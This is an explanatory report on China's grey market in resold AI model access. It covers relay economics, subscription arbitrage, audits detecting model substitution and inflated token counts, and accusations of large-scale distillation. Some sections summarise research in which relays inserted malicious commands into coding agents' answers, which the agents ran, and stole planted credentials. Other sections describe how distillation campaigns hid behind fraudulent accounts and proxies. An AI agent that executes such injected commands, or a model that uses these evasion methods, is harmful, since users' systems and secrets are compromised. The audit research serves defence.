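The Chinese authorities can do more harm to an operator because they can act against the person as well as the accounts. Tech星球 reports that Shanghai police detained one relay operator in May 2026 and released him on bail after 37 days. On 15 September, China's internet regulator included a relay in its published enforcement cases for the first time, according to 钛媒体. The regulator warned the Jiangsu company for skipping the required security assessment and ordered it to correct this. These cases make the business look riskier than it did in the spring, but a warning is a mild penalty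 for a profitable company.

### How a lawful aggregator differs

OpenRouter, an American company, also gives customers one connection to many AI models. 钛媒体 reports that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 80 suppliers. To a programmer, the service looks almost the same as a relay.

Lawful aggregators and relays differ in how they get their tokens. Qian explains that aggregators have agreements with the AI companies and charge standard rates, while relays hide the real customer. People use an aggregator so they don't have to open an account with every supplier and can choose a model by price, speed or reliability. This can be a valuable business without deep discounts. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy the aggregator OpenRouter, reportedly for more than $8 billion.

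An aggregator that pays close to the official price can't sell at 15% of it for long unless someone covers the loss. Tech星球 reports that the founder of one new Chinese service promised to spend at least 100,000 yuan a day on subsidies, so a low price alone doesn't prove that a seller is using improper accounts. But customers have reason to ask who is covering the loss. Some Chinese resellers are now seeking official authorisation from AI companies, and 钛媒体 expects them to charge more than grey-market sellers.

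### Free credits, spare quota, discounts and stolen cards

Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of free credit, according to Qian, and account merchants open large numbers of them to collect it. There is good evidence that people do this to AI services generally. Lenhard saw it as an engineer at a company that passed customers' requests to AI models. But $5 of credit sells for only 5 yuan (75 cents) at the usual relay price, and the merchant still has to pay for a phone number. A relay would need 1,600 such accounts to supply $8,000 of use. Some AI companies also give start-ups several months of free use, which would be worth much more per account.

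The evidence for spare quota is weaker. Qian lists it among the sources people in the trade discuss publicly, and Tech星球 says employees of large technology companies have connected private relays to their employers' cheap or unlimited access. Neither gives a specific case or an amount. Nobody has shown how much unused quota reaches the market, though many customers surely have some.

Qian also mentions education and corporate discounts. Tech星球 says resellers can get company discounts of about 30%, which would cut the cost per dollar of use from 6.67 yuan to 4.67, still nearly five times the usual relay price. There is no comparable figure for education discounts. Ordinary company accounts no longer offer a cheap flat-price plan either. By April 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic charged large companies the listed API price for their coding tools, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and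 OpenAI have found product-market fit*.

A reseller who uses stolen cards pays nothing for the tokens and could sell them at almost any price. Lenhard also describes operators who pay with a card, use the tokens and then dispute the charge. He has worked on this kind of fraud and read the operators' discussions, so some of it probably reaches the relays. The amount is unknown, and Qian could not determine how much of the supply comes from stolen cards.

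### The arithmetic of a shared subscription

Subscription arbitrage means reselling use of a flat-price plan to people who would otherwise pay the higher per-token price. It is the best-documented source of cheap tokens, since plan prices are public and any subscriber can test how much use a plan allows. Qian and Tech星球 report that resellers split plans among customers.

Anthropic's largest individual plan costs $200 a month, or about 1,330 yuan. A reseller who charges 1 yuan per dollar of official token price has to sell about $1,330 of usage to recover that. Sales beyond that cover other costs or are profit, until the account reaches its limit. Further usage then costs the standard API price, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, so reselling it at 1 yuan per dollar would lose money.

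Anthropic describes its usage limits only as multiples of a cheaper plan, so outsiders have had to measure the limits' dollar value. *What a Claude Max weekly limit is actually worth (in API dollars)* reports on 80 automated coding tasks that Dobrushskiy recorded in spring 2026. He compared each task's API price with the share of the weekly limit it used, and estimated that the $200 plan provides about $1,100 of API usage a week, or about $4,730 a month. He considers this a lower bound.

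SemiAnalysis tested every Anthropic and OpenAI plan in June. It found that the $200 Claude plan allowed up to about $8,000 of use a month and the $200 ChatGPT plan up to about $14,000, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. Both amounts are calculated at API prices, and serving the tokens costs the companies much less.

The two estimates for Claude may be closer than they look. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised the weekly limits on its coding tool by 50% from 13 May. If Dobrushskiy ran his test before then, the same increase would raise his figure to about $7,100.

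Since 14 September the limits have been 25% above the old standard, down 17% from the promotion, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Reece (2026). This lowers the two estimates to about $5,900 and $6,700 a month. The table shows how different limits affect a reseller, and its last column gives the lowest price that covers the cost of a fully used plan.

| Monthly use a $200 plan allows, at API prices | Share the reseller must sell at 1 yuan per dollar | Lowest price per dollar of use |
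|---|---|---|
| $1,330 | 100% | 1.00 yuan |
| $3,300 (half the higher current estimate) | 40% | 0.40 yuan |
| $4,730 (Dobrushskiy, spring 2026) | 28% | 0.28 yuan |
| $5,900 (Dobrushskiy, adjusted to current limits) | 23% | 0.23 yuan |
| $6,700 (SemiAnalysis, adjusted to current limits) | 20% | 0.20 yuan |
| $8,000 (SemiAnalysis, June 2026) | 17% | 0.17 yuan |
| $14,000 (ChatGPT, June 2026) | 10% | 0.10 yuan |

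A $200 Claude plan costs a reseller 1,330 yuan. At current limits, selling all of the plan's usage at 1 yuan per dollar of official API pricing brings in 5,900 to 6,700 yuan. Halving the limits would double the break-even price, but only to about 0.4 yuan. Anthropic would have to cut the limits by nearly 80% to make reselling at 1 yuan unprofitable. Resellers could then charge 2 yuan and still undercut the official API price by 70%, while honest subscribers would lose most of the usage they pay for.

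A reseller whose account is banned after a week barely recovers the cost of the plan, even after selling every token, because one week's allowance is worth about $1,400 to $1,550 at current limits. But according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, each account's allowance resets at a fixed time every week, regardless of when the subscription began. A reseller who uses one full allowance just before the reset and another just after it could sell twice as much within a few days.

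In an example from Tech星球, a reseller divides each of 100 Claude Max accounts among 20 customers, who each pay $50 a month. The reseller takes in $100,000 a month and spends $20,000 on the plans, at $200 each. The example leaves out commissions, servers, support and replacements for banned accounts, which have to come out of the remaining $80,000.

If those customers share the $8,000 of use that SemiAnalysis measured in June, each gets $400 of use for $50. That is 12.5% of the official price, or about 0.83 yuan per dollar, close to what relays usually charge. Sharing plans can therefore explain the typical price without fraud. The reseller also gains when customers don't use their full balance. Tech星球 says, without giving a source, that 90% of people who buy a 199-yuan package don't finish it.

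The cheapest offers are harder to explain this way. Lenhard's 0.13 yuan per dollar is below the 0.17 yuan that even a fully used Claude plan cost under June's generous limits. A seller who paid for the plan would lose money unless customers left a substantial part of their packages unused. Otherwise the accounts must be stolen or nearly free, or the seller must have other income, such as from model substitution or selling records of customers' conversations.

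### How the plans have changed since May 2026

The $100 and $200 Claude plans still cost the same, but their limits have changed several times. On 6 May Anthropic doubled the amount subscribers could use in any five-hour period and stopped reducing it at busy times, according to a guide by Verdent, a software company. The 50% increase in weekly limits followed a week later. Both changes gave resellers more to sell for the same money.

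New terms that Anthropic had announced for June could have hurt resellers. The terms covered programs that use Claude automatically, including other companies' apps, but Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that such programs still draw on the subscription's ordinary limits. On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans, which gives resellers a little more to sell.

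Anthropic sets tighter limits on its best models. In July it let subscribers on the higher plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and those plans now have a separate weekly limit for Fable. If that limit is still half, a reseller whose customers all want Fable can sell only about $3,000 to $3,300 worth of it a month from each $200 plan. The lowest workable price would then be 0.40 to 0.45 yuan per dollar of usage, unless other customers bought the rest of the allowance for weaker models.

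On 30 October Anthropic renamed the $200 plan Ultra and removed its five-hour limit for verified accounts. The weekly limit is still ten times that of the basic Pro plan. 梦瑶 (2026) explains in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* that the old name, Max 20x, referred to the five-hour limit. The $100 plan has five times Pro's weekly limit, so two of them give a reseller about as much use as one Ultra plan, for the same money. Dobrushskiy's measurements in the spring had already shown this.

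Removing the five-hour limit still helps resellers. Twenty people in the same time zone tend to work the same hours, so a shared account could reach the limit every afternoon and still end the week with some of its weekly allowance unused. A reseller with a verified account can now sell more of that allowance.

However, Anthropic does not verify every account. It considers payment records and other account history, and a phone check at purchase is not enough on its own, according to 林 (2026), in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*. New accounts therefore stay limited for a while, which probably makes older accounts more valuable on the grey market.

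智东西 reports that OpenAI doubled the limits on its $100, $200 and $500 Pro plans on 30 October. If the $200 plan still allowed about $14,000 of use before then, it now allows about $28,000, and a reseller who sells all of it can cover the plan's cost by charging 0.05 yuan per dollar of use. This is a rough guess, because OpenAI may have changed its limits or prices since SemiAnalysis tested them in June.

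### How large is the trade?

Nobody has measured the size of the resale market. The Information estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of resellers, according to 안. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models, according to one person who works there. This suggests that the business is fairly open in a district full of universities and technology companies, but one building can't show how common resellers are in the rest of China.

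The number of accounts would be hard to estimate even if the number of resellers were known exactly, because a relay may hold dozens or hundreds of Claude accounts, according to 안. If 30,000 resellers each had 300 Ultra plans, they would pay Anthropic $1.8 billion a month. That is two thirds of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the first half of 2026, which averaged $2.7 billion (about $16.3 billion in total, according to 智东西). It is not believable that grey-market resellers in China provided that much of it.

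With 2,000 resellers and 30 plans each, the payments would be $12 million a month, less than half a percent of Anthropic's revenue. The true figure is probably much closer to this lower estimate, because many resellers share the same pools. But the two estimates differ by a factor of 150, even though both are based on the same published description of the trade.

Claims about traffic are equally doubtful. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who said he had received 20 terabytes on his first day online. At four bytes per token, that would be 5 trillion tokens. 钛媒体 reports OpenRouter figures of 172 trillion tokens for one week of October, or about 25 trillion a day. On its first day, the user's relay would have handled a fifth as much as OpenRouter, one of the world's best-known aggregators. That is hard to believe, even allowing for the formatting and other data in any transfer.

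Tech星球 also reports that the subsidised Chinese service had 1.7 million registered users within a week of its launch. The figure came from the founder, who had an incentive to publicise it, and registrations can overstate use because people sign up for free tokens they never use.

Anthropic's own data are more reliable but measure something different. The company closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, 钛媒体 reports. The total covers every country and every kind of violation, and a single account merchant may have opened thousands of those accounts. Qian also notes that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in April. Chinese users often connect through servers there, so some of that use is probably theirs, but Singapore also has many technology companies and only about six million people.

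Much of the reporting goes back to the same sources. 안 and Schmalbach both rely on Qian for important parts of their accounts, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that her account rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Lenhard and Tech星球 add their own observations, but Lenhard writes for a security company, and Tech星球 got much of its information about profits from people who earn money in the business. The evidence on prices is much better because reporters can read them on the sellers' websites.

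Those prices have fallen far enough to drive out some sellers. Tech星球 reported in June that relays buying through official channels had a margin of only about 30%, and that some new ones closed within a week. It said most stories of people earning a million yuan a month dated from early 2026, when there was less competition. Even then, much of the money came from selling courses on how to start a relay.

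## Testing what the buyer of resold access receives

A relay service can cut its costs through model substitution, answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Software normally has an encrypted connection to the AI company, but a relay customer's connection ends at the relay, which reads the request and opens a second connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the customer's software cannot tell the AI company's exact answer from a substitute from the outside. Each answer comes with a model name and a token count, but the relay's operator can change both.

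A cryptographic signature from the AI company would let customers check that nobody had altered an answer. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found no company that provides one, so an auditor has to work from the answers themselves.

### Comparing answers with the official service

The simplest test is to send the same questions to the relay and the official service and compare how many each answers correctly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German research institute for information security, did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They identified 17 relays from the published code of research papers and found that 187 papers had used one. They tested the answers of only three relays, between September and December 2025, although Qian writes that they audited all 17. They tested eight models at each of the three and ran every test three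 times.

In the best-known result, the official service for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions from the US medical licensing exam, while the three relays averaged about 37%. On legal questions, the relays were 40 to 43 points behind. Gemini-2.5-flash was the worst case in the audit. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, all three relays scored within 1.3 points of the official service on the same medical questions.

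Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real Gemini model but turned off or reduced its thinking stage, in which it works through a problem before answering. That would save money, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because DeepSeek-Chat, which has no thinking stage, got about 73% of the medical questions right through its official service. A changed prompt or answers cut short could also have lowered the score, and a benchmark alone can't show which of these was the cause.

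The test requires official access, which most customers in China lack, and questions on which good models score higher than cheap ones. On graduate-level science questions, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. An auditor using only those questions would miss a swap between the two. Competition mathematics separated them better, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

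### Comparing samples and identifying a model's traits

Model equality testing doesn't require correct answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to both services many times and calculates how likely the differences would be if one model had produced all the answers. Zhang and colleagues found significant differences in 40 of 66 comparisons. On their own servers, where they knew which model was running, the test missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of servers running the promised model. A closely related model can pass, and a relay that serves the promised model can fail because its settings differ. A failed test also doesn't identify the model being served.

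Fingerprinting is meant to identify which model is answering. The auditor sends chosen prompts and compares traits of the answers with those of known models, 60 in this audit. On the researchers' own servers, fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest servers. At the relays, 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%) matched the wrong model.

Some of those 11 mismatches may not be fraud. In four, the fingerprint matched a stronger or newer model than the customer had requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a relay is unlikely to make that switch to save money. At two relays, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in competition mathematics. A model that small could not come so close, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the relays sent only some requests to another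 model. The evidence of substitution is stronger for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which matched the company's non-reasoning model at two relays. At one of them, it also scored 39 points below the official version in mathematics.

Fingerprinting can't identify a model that is missing from the library, and it can miss bad settings. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three relays despite its medical score of 37%.

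### Twenty relays tested in October 2026

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sell OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models mostly got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the results with fresh answers from the official service.

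Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price were flagged, as were two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 7% of the time. In the CISPA audit, price did not predict accuracy. A low price is therefore a reason for suspicion, but paying full price does not guarantee that the buyer receives the advertised model.

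Opus 5 scored 41.8% through one cheap relay and 99.2% through official access. The gap would be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers picked test questions that cheap models get wrong.

A relay can also switch to another model for only some requests. To see whether their test would catch this, Wu and colleagues mixed real answers from the expensive models with answers from cheaper ones. The test caught the substitution 94% of the time when Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 replaced Opus 5 in a tenth of the answers, but only 4% of the time when OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra in a quarter of them. These rates are optimistic because the researchers had used the same cheap models' answers to choose the test questions.

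Some results changed when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. They flagged six of the nine relays again, along with two that had passed. One of those two charged the full official price. Some of its Astra answers now said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others to the same question were correct. That would fit a relay sending part of its traffic to an older model.

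The percentages may not apply to the relays that most people in China use. Wu and colleagues chose services that had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States. They also asked only single questions, which would miss faults that appear only in long conversations. The audit method in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) covers those faults, as well as billing and delays.

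### Extra tokens and lost savings

Five of the 20 relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens, while three relays counted about 4,400. A relay might add hidden instructions to every request or report a false number. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of the five, and the customer there paid for the extra tokens.

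That relay charged $1.50 per million new input tokens, $0.15 per million cached (recently stored) ones and $7.50 per million output tokens. Most of the extra tokens were cached, so they added only about $0.0009 per question. But a typical answer cost about $0.001, so the extra tokens raised the price of a short question by roughly 80%. They would add little to the price of a coding request that already contained 100,000 tokens.

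Customers can overpay even when the token count is accurate, because they lose the discount on cached text when the relay switches accounts. At this relay's prices, the same text would cost ten times as much. Qian thinks some operators may drive up usage deliberately, though outsiders can't easily distinguish this from ordinary account switching. Customers can look for lost discounts by checking how many of their tokens the relay bills as cached.

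### Altered answers and stolen credentials

A coding assistant runs commands on its user's computer, so a relay that changes an answer can do much more harm than giving bad advice. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted malicious commands into answers on their way to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. None of the four stopped the commands without extra safeguards. The researchers used their own relay, so the experiment shows what a dishonest operator could do.

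Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free relays and found that one of the paid relays and eight of the free ones inserted malicious code. The researchers also sent cloud-computing credentials through the relays as bait, and someone used the credentials sent through 17 of them. One relay emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that the researchers had planted.

All the thefts involved free relays, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a detailed summary of the study. One relay inserted code only after a customer's first 50 requests, so a quick test would have missed it.

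Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from the relays they tested. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because if one paid relay in 28 inserts malicious code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such relay about half the time. Wu and colleagues also sent no credentials and ran no commands, so a relay that waits for either would have looked harmless.

### Do relays keep and sell their customers' data?

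Relays can keep the prompts and code that customers send. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. Crosley reports that the researchers could read about 13 gigabytes of prompts and answers. The traffic included 440 coding sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. Customers could not have known about the decoys, because they see only the first relay in a chain. The 17 relays with stolen credentials show that someone searches this traffic for valuables.

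There is much less evidence that operators systematically sell the records. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays secretly keep user data and resell it to AI developers for training. The notice, published in Xinhua's *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026), names no relay or buyer and describes no case. The ministry also worries that relays send Chinese data abroad, which gives it a separate reason to discourage their use.

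Some Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit by selling the records, but she says the systematic collection and sale of records is unverified. She also points to public datasets of Claude's reasoning whose source is unclear. These show that people collect and share Claude's answers, but the answers could have come from ordinary accounts.

Customers can't find out by testing whether a relay keeps their data, because it can store everything they send without changing the answers it returns. A company that sends its source code through a relay has to assume that the operator might copy it.

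### The price per correct answer

Suppose an answer from the official Gemini-2.5-flash service costs 1 cent. With 83.82% of answers correct, each correct answer costs 1.19 cents (1 ÷ 0.8382). A relay with a 90% discount would charge 0.1 cents per answer. With 37% of answers correct, each correct answer would cost 0.27 cents (0.1 ÷ 0.37), which is 77% cheaper than the official service even though most of the relay's answers are wrong. At that accuracy, the relay is cheaper per correct answer as long as it charges less than 44% of the official price.

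None of the three relays in the CISPA audit sold this model at a 90% discount. One charged about 72% of the official price and another 109%, so a correct answer from either cost more than one bought officially. The third charged 29% for input and 80% for output, so it was cheaper per correct answer only for customers who sent at least 20 times as many tokens as they received. These comparisons assume the relays' answers were as long as the official ones. If the relays had turned off the thinking stage, their answers would have been shorter and cheaper.

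The table shows how other costs change the result. It keeps the same accuracy figures and the official price of 1 cent per answer.

| Case | Official service, cents per correct answer | Relay, cents per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% discount, no other costs | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 90% discount, but the relay counts five times as many tokens | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 85% discount, but lost caching triples the bill | 1.19 | 1.22 |
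| 90% discount, and each wrong answer costs the customer 1 cent | 1.39 | 1.97 |
| 90% discount, and checking each answer costs 1 cent | 2.39 | 2.97 |
| 28% discount, as at one audited relay | 1.19 | 1.95 |

At a 90% discount, a relay would have to inflate the whole bill about 4.4 times to lose its advantage, which is unlikely in long coding sessions but possible for short questions. The third case uses the usual relay discount from the previous section, 85%, and losing the saving on cached text is enough to cancel it.

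Checking time matters far more. The relay becomes more expensive once checking an answer costs over 0.61 cents, which is less than one second of work for someone paid $30 an hour. The same is true if the customer checks nothing but loses over 0.61 cents through each wrong answer. A relay this inaccurate therefore saves money only when checking is almost free, for example when a programmer already has automatic tests for the code.

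Even then, asking a relay again may not get the customer the right answer. On one medical question, all three relays gave the same wrong answer in all three runs, while the official service was right every time.

Customers who receive a substitute model may also be paying more than it costs elsewhere. One audited relay charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download for free.

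## Judging what model access gives a developer short of chips

Someone in China who uses Claude through a relay gets answers computed on chips that Anthropic pays for. Most customers want only the answer, such as working code or a translated contract, and have no further use for the exchange.

An AI developer can also save the exchange and use it for distillation, training its own model on Claude's answers. If the model learns enough, the developer gets some of the results of Anthropic's training without needing the chips Anthropic used.

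These two benefits need separate tests. Anyone who knows roughly how many tokens a developer received can estimate the borrowed computing as a number of H100s. The value of the answers as training data depends on how much a model learns from them, which only experiments can show.

### How a developer distils a model

Distillation originally had a narrower, technical meaning. In the version RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* describes, a small student model learns to match all the probabilities that a stronger teacher model assigns to possible next tokens. Customers can't do this with Claude because, as Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an API doesn't reveal those probabilities. They can only train on the text Claude writes.

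The developer first needs prompts, ideally tasks whose results a computer can check. Finding good prompts is often the hardest part, according to Lambert's later piece, *How distillation is used today*. The developer sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the replies and throws out the bad ones, such as programs that fail their tests. It then trains the student to predict each remaining reply one token at a time, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

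A teacher model's replies are much more useful for training if they include its reasoning as well as its final answer. Anthropic now returns only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and Google hides Gemini's. Much of the effort in the campaigns described below went into getting the full reasoning anyway.

Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. The student attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A teacher can write the tasks or do the scoring, but the student has to make the attempts itself. Generating them takes most of the computing in this stage, according to Lambert, so the developer needs to own or rent chips for it.

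### The accusations of 2026

In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training its R1 model on reasoning taken from OpenAI. On 12 February 2026, the company told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had hidden the source of their requests behind "obfuscated third-party routers" and written code to collect outputs automatically, according to The News. This had continued despite OpenAI's attempts to stop it, Taipei Times (2026) reports.

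Google has said that attackers used more than 100,000 prompts trying to clone Gemini, according to an NBC News report cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026). In April, Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress that xAI has made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and respond to politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

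Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo on 23 April about "industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors. He wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" but conceded, according to Asia Times, that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

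In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest such campaign it knew of (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

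By September, Anthropic had found a much larger one. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives minimum counts for five of them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
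| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would double-count some exchanges. If the June count was complete, Alibaba made at least 122 million of the exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Either the campaign sped up or Anthropic had missed much of it in June.

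According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its replies as if they came from a Kimi or DeepSeek model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Model substitution usually gives customers a cheaper model than they asked for, but these customers got a more expensive one. The companies also sent customers' data abroad without their knowledge, including, in one case, live credentials for a Russian government database.

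Xiaomi stored its customers' sessions and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a relay service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

In May, Qian could not determine whether anyone sells relay customers' records to AI laboratories. Anthropic has since named a buyer in the SenseTime case, which partly answers the question, but it did not identify the seller or give the volume or price.

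The US government made its own accusations on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

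The agencies give only vague figures. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports them as billions of tokens from millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges on its models alone in a few months of 2026.

### The replies and the outside evidence

Alibaba and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the accusations against them. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the US government's claims and said Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, called distillation a common technique and the June accusation an attempt to hold China back. A centre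 at Fudan University in Shanghai read the White House memo as a sign of American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open models.

The most specific reply came from Moonshot. In July Kratsios accused the company of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make its Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports the exchange.

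Fable was also available for three days in June, but that hardly changes the argument, and Lambert also thinks Fable came too late to have contributed to K3's training. But the reply covers only Fable, while Anthropic's September evidence against Moonshot concerns Opus, an older line of Claude models that Moonshot could have used for months.

Anthropic can count requests to its own models better than anyone else, but outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. It also competes with those companies and openly supports export controls. If accurate, some of the details it gave in February are hard to explain innocently. It said that request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

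The models' writing provides some independent evidence. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models and asked other models which laboratory's model had written each text. The most accurate models were right 98% of the time for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but at most 35% for the other eight laboratories. They usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT.

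The Kimi result fits Anthropic's account, but the Qwen result fits less well because Anthropic says Alibaba trained the three previous versions of Qwen on Claude. Alibaba may have used GPT as well, or the style may come from the large amount of AI-written text on the public web. A similar style doesn't show that the models reason equally well.

### Laboratory campaigns and the consumer trade

Qian found that the relay trade is a much larger market than the White House and Anthropic describe, and that most of its customers have no interest in training a model. She argues that both misread the trade when they present networks of thousands of accounts as the work of a few Chinese laboratories trying to extract American models.

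Anthropic's own reports support her point about the accounts. In February it described one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed laboratory traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In September it found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts it had traced to Alibaba. The number of accounts in a network therefore reflects the size of a relay's whole business, and the laboratory may be only one of its customers. The February and June disclosures involved about 49,000 accounts, less than half a percent of the 11.4 million Anthropic closed worldwide in the first half of 2026.

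But a broad consumer trade doesn't rule out laboratory campaigns inside it. Students and hobbyists would not send the same kind of prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, which is the pattern that Anthropic says identifies distillation. Qian published her article in May, before Anthropic's account of SenseTime's purchases and MiniMax's relay. If that account is right, the consumer trade hides the laboratories' requests among millions of others and produces records that they can buy without contacting Anthropic.

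### How much computing did 151 million exchanges take?

A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for every token it processes. (Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token, which may be a small part of the total.) Anthropic has not published the size of Opus or the average length of these exchanges. As an illustration, suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and each exchange is 5,000 tokens long:

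- 151 million exchanges of 5,000 tokens make 755 billion tokens.
- At 200 billion operations per token, that is about 1.5 × 10^23 operations.
- An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it does about 396 trillion.
- One chip would need about 380 million seconds, or 12 years.

The campaign therefore used about 12 H100-years. A real service would need several times more. Chips that answer users spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they fall well below 40%, which is closer to what a good training run achieves. The exchanges may also have been longer. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each for the February campaigns. The table gives the total in H100-years.

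| Tokens per exchange | 40% utilisation | 10% utilisation | 5% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12 | 48 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 97 | 194 |
| 25,000 | 60 | 242 | 484 |

The largest figure in the table equals only about 1,900 H100s running for three months. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent around a million H100e abroad, more than 500 times as many. A model twice as large would double every number in the table, and savings on cached text would reduce them, but the borrowed computing would still be small in either case.

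The same calculation makes it unlikely that Moonshot was trying to save chips when it forwarded its customers' requests. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 of these requests in one ten-day period. At 5,000 tokens each and 10% utilisation, about four H100s could have answered them all. Moonshot would hardly have needed a network of 5,380 accounts to save so few chips, so it more likely wanted better answers, training data or both.

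Training on the answers doesn't take many chips either. Training needs about six operations per active parameter per token, so a student with 30 billion active parameters could learn from all 755 billion tokens with about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, nearly as many as it took to generate them. This weakens Anthropic's February argument that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips and that export controls therefore limit it. The controls limit the stages before and after distillation much more. Training the same student from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about 18 times the computing obtained from Anthropic, and reinforcement learning would add to that.

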